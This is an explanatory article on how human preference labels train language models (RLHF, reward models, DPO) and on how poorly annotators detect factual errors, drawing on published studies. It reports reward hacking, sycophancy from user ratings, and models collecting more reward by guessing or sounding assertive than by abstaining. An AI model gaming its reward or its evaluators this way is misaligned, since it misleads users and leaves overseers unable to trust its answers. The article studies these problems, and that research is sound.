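# Human Preference Labels as a Training Signal Against Hallucination, and How Well People Detect Factual Errors

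## How do human preferences become a training signal, and what is a hallucination?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In its initial training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent and gives it broad knowledge but is not enough to make its answers true. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

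Developers train the model further on people's judgements. They show people two or more answers to the same request, record which answer each person judged better, and adjust the model to produce answers like the preferred ones more often. Each recorded judgement is called a preference label. An annotator is someone paid to produce these labels, unlike a user who clicks a feedback button while using a product.

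Developers want preference labels to encourage truthfulness, among other things. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) list honesty as an aim alongside helpfulness and harmlessness, and explain it as not fabricating information or misleading the user. Labels can serve that aim only if annotators notice false statements and what they notice affects the training signal.

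### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*). Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. When models began answering questions without a source document, the meaning widened again to include false statements about the world.

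The field now uses two standards, faithfulness and factuality. A statement is faithful if it agrees with the source text or image the model received, and factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both classify hallucinations by this distinction, but *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies several overlapping schemes and describes the terminology as unsettled.

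Liu and colleagues give examples of a faithfulness error and a factuality error. In the first, a news article reports that a company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but a model writes in its summary that TechCorp exceeded expectations. In the second, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami, "for his masterful novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism". The winner was Jon Fosse.

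The standards can also conflict. If a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is factual but unfaithful. A summary that adds a true detail missing from the article is also factual but unfaithful, although *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the additions that models made to news summaries were wrong. Liu and colleagues want anyone who measures hallucination to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. They would label a claim "unknown" if this standard cannot settle it, whereas the summarisation researchers would count it as a hallucination.

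The distinction determines how much work an annotator must do to judge an answer well. Anyone who reads the TechCorp article on the screen can find the contradiction. But nothing on the screen names Jon Fosse, so the annotator has to know the correct answer already or leave the task to look it up. The Murakami answer gives them little reason to check, because it is fluent and its remark about his themes is true.

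### From video clips to text

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a high numerical reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so the researchers learned it from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task that suited the method because a short clip shows nearly everything a viewer needs to judge it.

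Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their annotators picked the best of four texts. For matters of style, such as a cheerful tone, 5,000 choices gave good results. Summarisation took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The team had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and it suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Even when annotators have the source text, then, their labels may reflect a shortcut rather than a full check of whether the summary is faithful to it.

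### One prompt through the pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a reward model, itself trained on preference labels, scores highly. The example below follows InstructGPT's procedure for a single prompt (the text to which the model responds), the Nobel question.

Before people compare any answers, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which annotators write example answers and the model is trained to imitate them. The fine-tuned model then generates several answers to the Nobel question, which differ because it draws its tokens partly at random. Suppose it generates four. The first is the Murakami answer, the second is just "Jon Fosse", the third is an abstention (a refusal to answer or a statement such as "I don't know"), and the fourth claims that nobody received the prize that year.

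An annotator receives these answers along with instructions. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when labelling for training, but the team reversed that order for the final evaluations. The paper prints the evaluation instructions. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic, another AI developer, asked workers to choose the more "helpful and honest" of two responses and told them that lying isn't helpful. It otherwise let them rely on their own intuitions and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with dead web links, which they could have detected by clicking.

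In the InstructGPT interface, the annotator first gives each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and ticks some yes/no boxes, then ranks all the answers, with ties allowed. An annotator who does not know who won, and does not look it up, could reasonably rank the Murakami answer first, because it responds to the question and gives a reason. A ranking of four answers without ties yields six pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators up to nine answers at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs.

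The pairs go to the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)}+e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_A$ to $y_B$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the reward for $y_A$ is higher by 1, it is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

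Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer would change nothing, so no particular score separates true answers from false ones. When both answers are false, the annotator's choice still marks one as preferred. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown and need not be correct.

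People also make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random. Random mistakes largely average out over many labels, but the reward model can learn mistakes that annotators share. If most annotators think Murakami was the winner, the model learns to score that answer higher, just as it would learn a real preference for clear prose. Disagreement among annotators might expose some of these cases, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator each, to limit costs. Where Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, their annotators made the same choice about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed in about 63% of cases.

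In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this stage, and its training objective is:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\ y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the policy generates. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers,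 and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy by generating answers, scoring them and shifting the policy toward those that score well.

Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps the outputs varied and stops the policy from producing kinds of text that the reward model can no longer score reliably. Without the penalty, the policy is prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. In one of their tasks, which rewarded positive sentiment, they expected an unconstrained policy to end up producing incoherent text.

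The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the starting model gave the Murakami and Fosse answers equal probability, the reward model scores Murakami higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy then favours Murakami by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1. The penalty does not correct this, because it pulls the policy back toward the starting model, which gave both answers equal probability.

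### The same labels without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by running the solution above in reverse. Solved for $r$, it expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, and subtraction is all that Bradley-Terry needs. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, the result is a loss for each labelled pair that developers can minimise directly:

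$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big),\qquad \text{where}\quad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $s(y)$ is the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply for answer $y$; the other symbols keep their meanings, and training averages the loss over all the labelled pairs. Minimising the loss makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, both measured against the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model implicitly provides the drift penalty. DPO needs one fewer network and no reinforcement-learning loop, but it uses the same labels, so an annotator's mistake about the Nobel Prize enters training just as easily.

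### What a label records

Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as two clips and a preference between them. Ziegler and colleagues stored the prompt, four texts and the number of the chosen text. The losses for InstructGPT and DPO both take a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. None of these formats has a field for "true" or "false". A person could rank answer A above answer B when A is true and B is false, when both are false, or when A is false but better written, and the label would be the same. The label also doesn't show calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

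Developers have sometimes collected more information from annotators than they used in training. InstructGPT's annotators had a yes/no field named "Hallucination", but the developers used it to compare finished models and left it out of the reward model's loss. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one response, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. To find out how often people miss falsehoods, researchers have to ask them separately whether an answer is correct. The usual measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accept as correct.

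Comparisons are one of several kinds of human signal, and the others leave different room for a judgement about truth.

| Signal | What the person supplies | How truth can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete example answer | Through what the writer knows or looks up |
| Comparison | A choice or ranking among answers | Only if it decides the choice |
| Rating | A number for a single answer | Mixed with other qualities, unless the scale is for accuracy alone |
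| Marked error span | The particular words that are wrong | Directly, for the errors the annotator finds |
| User thumbs | A click up or down on one answer | Only as one possible reason for the click |

Comparisons became standard largely because they are easier to make. Lambert observes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. In practice, comparisons and ratings overlap. In many interfaces, labellers choose a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and training commonly reduces the result to a binary choice. Marked spans provide more information per answer but make the labelling task more complicated.

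Users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists these ratings among the signals the company's models learn from. In a follow-up, OpenAI disclosed that its April 2025 update had added a reward based on thumbs data from ChatGPT, and that this may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

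### What is public in 2026

Developers disclose little about how they collect preference data. Lambert considers this collection process one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers gathered it. The largest recent human datasets tied to released models are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

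In the commercial process he describes, a developer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor's workforce delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. Teams expect to discard more labels from the early batches than from later ones. Because models write differently, teams also want labels on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, which makes it hard to stockpile labels in advance.

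People still do this work for leading models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions workers on data platforms who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' policies. Developers also train on preference labels from other AI models, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

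## Why might human labels teach a model to stop inventing facts?

Preference labels do not record whether an answer is true, but according to a well-known argument, training on them should reduce hallucination in a way that training on example answers cannot. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented the argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, and Goldberg (2023) soon wrote it out in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. It combines a claim about imitation with a claim about rewards.

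The claim about imitation concerns supervised fine-tuning. The Decoder, a news site that covered the talk, reports Schulman's example of a fine-tuning question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, paired with the answer "Solo". This example teaches a model to report what it knows if it learned the fact in its initial training, but otherwise teaches it to answer such questions with a confident title, whether or not the title is right. The person who wrote the example gave a correct answer but could not tell which facts the model had already learned.

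Goldberg argues that when a model is trained on an answer but lacks the fact behind it, it may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it may generalise from it and learn to make things up. His argument covers only questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, not fiction or summaries of a supplied text, so it concerns factuality rather than faithfulness.

The same problem arises when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, as some were doing with ChatGPT's answers in 2023. The small model stores fewer facts, and Schulman predicted that it would learn to hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that it may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the larger model abstained on them.

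Leo Gao described the underlying difficulty in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning is training by imitation. A model trained this way will request missing information about as often as the person it imitates, although the right rate depends on the model's own knowledge. If the person knows more, the model fills the gaps with guesses and acts on them as confidently as the person acted on real information.

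A reward works differently because it applies to answers the model itself produced. Answers the model invents are usually wrong and score badly, while answers based on what it knows are usually right and score well. Over many questions, the model gets the most reward by answering when it knows the answer and abstaining when it doesn't. The person scoring an answer has to know whether it is right, but not what the model knows.

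Schulman thought imitation can show a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, while reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. Goldberg also suggests starting with some imitation, because the scorer can't reward abstentions if the model never says "I don't know". He proposes a very high reward for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. He warns that this is hard to get right and that the model may abstain too often.

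### Experiments on imitation

When Goldberg wrote his note, the claim about imitation was still a conjecture, and some readers doubted it in the comments. One pointed out that fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so the model might just learn the new facts, as it does in initial training, without forming a habit of guessing.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and first worked out which answers the model already knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and from each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was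 the case for about 36% of the facts.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy peaked on a separate set of questions, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped.

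The damage extended to facts the model had known well. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, a copy trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after full training. Across all the runs, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every ten percentage points of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every ten that consisted of known facts.

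So the commenter was partly right, because the model did learn the new facts, but it got worse at others. It also got worse, though less so, at kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" could make it worse at "Who founded Y?". Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge. Storing new facts may instead have disturbed the old ones, and their results do not fully distinguish between these explanations. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a "forgetting law" in its account of the problem.

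To test a remedy, Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset that was half known and half unknown facts and replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". A model trained on the original dataset answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point, but only 38.8% after full training. The model trained on the relabelled dataset answered 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training did not reduce that accuracy. At the early stopping point, relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers from 43% to about 36%.

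The experiment covered only one model and short answers, because classifying the facts took more than 15 million queries. Gekhman and colleagues cite other work that is consistent with their results. Ghosal and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more factual than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Ren and colleagues got similar results with multiple-choice questions and shorter training. Lin and colleagues, who developed the FLAME method, found that training on answers written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models kept their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the models had already learned.

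In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) expected that a model faced with a question beyond its knowledge would give the kind of answer it had seen for other such questions in fine-tuning. To test this, they used Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The resulting model tended to pick the correct letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its choices approached an even split between B and C.

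They repeated the test on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were scattered over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, and it abstained no more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Examples of abstention therefore have to be paired with questions the model cannot answer.

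These experiments support the claim about imitation but weaken Goldberg's conclusion that developers "must" use reinforcement learning. Imitation can teach abstention if developers first find out what the model knows, which both teams did by sampling its answers. Training with a reward has the advantage of not needing this step.

### An experiment on rewards

Kang and colleagues also tested the claim about rewards. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, giving it 2 points for a correct answer and taking away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, abstaining also lost the model 3 points, and it guessed more as questions became less familiar. It abstained more in the other version, where abstaining scored 0. With that scoring, a guess is worth making only if it has a better than 60% chance of being right.

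The scores came from an answer key, which catches every error. The experiment shows that a reward can teach a model to abstain when the scorer is always right and ranks abstaining above a mistake. It does not show that human annotators provide such a reward.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Models still guess, which is puzzling if rewards can teach them to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

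Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to initial training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from a text that mentions it. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model whose probabilities match its training data will get such facts wrong at a rate roughly equal to or above the share that appeared exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, we should expect the model to invent an answer for at least 20% of all birthdays. This result applies to the model before fine-tuning. Later training could in principle remove these errors, since a model that always said "I don't know" would make none.

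The rest of their explanation is about scoring. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above 0. Students have the same reason to fill in every blank on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower under its grading guide than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

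Whether the relabelled PaLM model does better than the ordinary one depends on the scoring. The relabelled model answers fewer questions correctly, 36% compared with 43%. But if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score about 14 points per 100 questions and the ordinary model about minus 14.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and set the penalty to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then beats abstaining when

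$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>t.$$

A confidence threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not fit its own formula.) The paper recommends stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adapt to it and nobody has to agree on one correct level of caution. It also recommends changing the main benchmarks, arguing that one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence while the main ones keep rewarding guesses.

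A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The survey of benchmarks shows how tests award points, but it does not measure how much those points shape training or how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed.

### When annotators miss some errors

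Benchmarks have answer keys, but annotators can miss an error. The following calculation, which is this reference's own illustration, adds missed errors to the scoring above. An answer the annotator approves earns 1, a falsehood the annotator catches earns $-c$, and an abstention earns 0. Annotators approve every true answer and catch a falsehood with probability $d$. A falsehood they miss earns 1, like any other approved answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

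$$p+(1-p)(1-d)-(1-p)\,d\,c \;=\; 1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+c).$$

Abstaining pays when this is below zero:

$$p<1-\frac{1}{d(1+c)}.$$

| Share of falsehoods caught ($d$) | Penalty ($c$) | Abstaining pays when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | never |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | never |
| 50% | 3 | 50% |

The first row is the usual benchmark rule, and with $d=1$ the formula matches the one from Kalai and colleagues. The third row has the same penalty as the second, but annotators catch only half of the falsehoods. Even an answer that is certain to be false then scores +1 half of the time and −1 the other half. That averages to zero, the same as abstaining, so the model can never gain by abstaining. Tripling the penalty brings the threshold back to 50%.

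A heavier penalty could therefore make up for missed errors, but developers who train only on preference labels do not set $c$ themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' rewards depends on how often people choose one over the other, not on how serious the error is. Suppose annotators prefer a correct answer to an abstention 95% of the time, and an abstention to a falsehood they have recognised 73% of the time. The reward gaps are then about 3 and 1, so the penalty is only a third as large as the reward for a correct answer. Even if annotators caught every falsehood, the model would do best to guess whenever it was more than 25% confident. According to The Decoder, Schulman raised the related problem in his talk that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better.

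### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on a model having some internal signal of whether its answer is likely to be right. Without one, a reward could only make the model answer more or less often across the board, whether its guesses were good or bad. The evidence for such a signal is fairly good for short questions. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's replies about its own certainty, and signals inside the network, helped predict whether its answers were right. They also include OpenAI's results for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning, when the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often they were correct. The fine-tuning experiments provide further evidence, because the models learned to abstain mainly on questions they would have got wrong.

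This explanation also assumes that annotators value abstention. If they dislike "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, their labels resemble the rewards in the version of Kang and colleagues' experiment where the model lost 3 points for abstaining and learned to guess. InstructGPT's annotators prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness when labelling training data, so they could easily have marked down an honest abstention.

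The model must also abstain often enough for the reward to reinforce abstaining, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this harder. Suppose the starting model abstains 1% of the time on some question, and an abstention earns a reward 1 higher than a guess. As in the Nobel example, a $\beta$ of 0.5 then multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 7.4, which raises the rate only to about 7%. Gao similarly noted in 2021 that the standard penalty resists corrections to a model's calibration as much as any other change.

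The assumption that annotators catch errors is the hardest to meet. Schulman acknowledged that labellers may lack the information to verify a claim, and said that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Errors are harder to catch in long answers, which usually mix true and false statements, and there may be one mistake in a hundred otherwise correct lines of code. Abstaining in a long answer mostly means leaving out a detail, so to reward this, an annotator has to prefer a shorter, plainer answer to one with an invented detail.

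A reward model trained on accurate labels can still give high scores to false claims. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can move the result further from what developers want. Kang and colleagues found an example when they trained models to write biographies and plot summaries. They trained two reward models on answers labelled with FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into separate facts and checks each against retrieved documents. The first was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model than Llama 2 7B. Many of the claims in those answers were true but unfamiliar to the reward model, and it came to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. The second was trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it did not overrate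 them.

The choice of reward model greatly affected the accuracy of the language models trained with it. In biographies, 47% of the stated facts were true after fine-tuning alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the second reward model also wrote less about subjects it had learned less about. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the model that was only fine-tuned named a town, two characters and the actors who played them, while the model trained with the second reward model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

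This is one reason to collect labels on answers from the model being trained. Another is that DPO often uses stored pairs of answers. If a different model wrote them, the preferred answer may contain facts that the model being trained does not know. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings on imitation may then also apply to DPO, though they did not test this.

Annotators are also unlikely to catch every kind of falsehood equally often, and a single penalty cannot correct for that. With a penalty of 3 in the formula above, the model does best to abstain when its confidence is below about 72% if annotators catch 90% of falsehoods, but it never gains by abstaining if they catch only 25%. Training would then remove only the invented answers that look wrong.

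## How well do people notice statements that are plausible but false?

In the formula above, $d$ is the share of falsehoods that annotators catch. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' judgements with their own careful checks. Their figures allow a rough estimate of $d$, which is low and drops further when the model writes confidently.

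In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on company chatbots and distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or needs checking), verification (checking it against a source) and reliance (using it in a decision). They find that studies often conflate the three. An annotator similarly has to suspect a statement, check it if necessary, and let the result decide the label, and can fail at any of these steps.

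### Ten kinds of error

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues hired crowdworkers through the website Prolific to mark each text yes or no for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's scope, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers call misrepresenting the request "inconsistency". It is a faithfulness error, because the request often contained a source text such as a news article.

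The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts by people. A separate group of workers scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. This task is close to ordinary preference labelling, where labellers aren't asked about errors individually.

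Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowers the overall score. This statistical method drops the kinds that contribute little. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. The four rarest kinds of error contributed nothing.

The low weight for factual errors may mean that the people scoring quality noticed the errors but did not mind them much, or that they did not notice them. The error marks, which came from other workers, were also unreliable, and this pulls a regression weight toward zero even if people care a great deal about the errors they recognise. The workers' agreement with one another suggests that this was a problem. Corrected for chance, it was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of the ten. Refusals are obvious, but when two people read the same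 false sentence, only one of them may doubt it.

Workers marked 8.3% of the human-written texts as factually wrong, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% of the four models' texts, which also raises doubts about the workers' judgments. Nobody independently checked the human texts in this experiment, so they may have contained more errors, but the workers may also have reacted to something other than truth.

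### How much the crowd missed

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions that changed their tone. The instructions asked for cautious and uncertain answers, authoritative and persuasive answers, very simple language, or very technical language. A fifth set of answers had no such instruction. The experiment covered 1,500 answers, and the researchers added an independent check by examining 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. They call their own ratings "expert", but they had designed the study and knew its hypothesis, and they concede that the ratings are not strictly unbiased.

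The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the largest share of the false answers that the crowd could have caught. This assumes that the researchers' marks are right, the answers they checked were typical, and every answer the crowd marked as wrong was wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by the crowd | Marked wrong by the researchers | Most the crowd can have caught |
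|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

These figures imply a false approval rate of at least 79% for ordinary answers and at least 91% for assertive ones. The crowd marked fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the researchers found more errors in the assertive answers. Technical language had little effect on the crowd, which suggests that a confident tone matters more.

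The individual percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. If the 300 checked examples were spread evenly, each row covers about 60 answers, and the researchers would have found fewer than ten errors in the cautious answers and about fifteen in the assertive ones. Chance could explain that difference, but it could hardly explain the gap between 4.3% and 20.3%. The experiment usually collected four judgements per answer and used the majority verdict, so an error that only one of the four workers spotted would count as missed. A single annotator might therefore do better than the table shows, or worse if the errors different people marked were often false alarms.

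In the earlier scoring formula, a model can gain by abstaining only if $c$, the penalty for a caught falsehood relative to the reward for an approved answer, is greater than $1/d-1$. With these estimates, that threshold is 3.7 at the 21% rate, 10 for assertive answers and 0.8 for cautious ones. A model that cannot tell whether it is right can therefore collect more reward by sounding more assertive than by abstaining.

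Readers also tended to rate assertive answers higher. Separate groups of workers rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Confidence may have made answers seem good, or good answers may have seemed confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models tested at the same level of perceived quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues later tested more directly whether preference training makes people approve more wrong answers.

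### Missing knowledge

The most obvious reason people miss a falsehood is that they don't know the truth. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions that few could answer from memory. One was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was its neighbour, French Guiana. Someone who knows that French Guiana is part of France could rule it out, but to most readers the two answers probably look equally likely. Plausible errors often give a wrong detail of the right type.

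Missing knowledge does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people also miss errors when everything they need is on the screen. Hosking and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this, since spotting an inconsistency with the request requires no outside knowledge. The crowd marked inconsistencies in 5.0% of ordinary answers and the researchers in 15.2%, so the crowd caught at most a third of them. That is better than the 21% for factual errors, but most of the inconsistencies still went unnoticed. Even with the source text on the screen, an annotator has to go back to it and compare.

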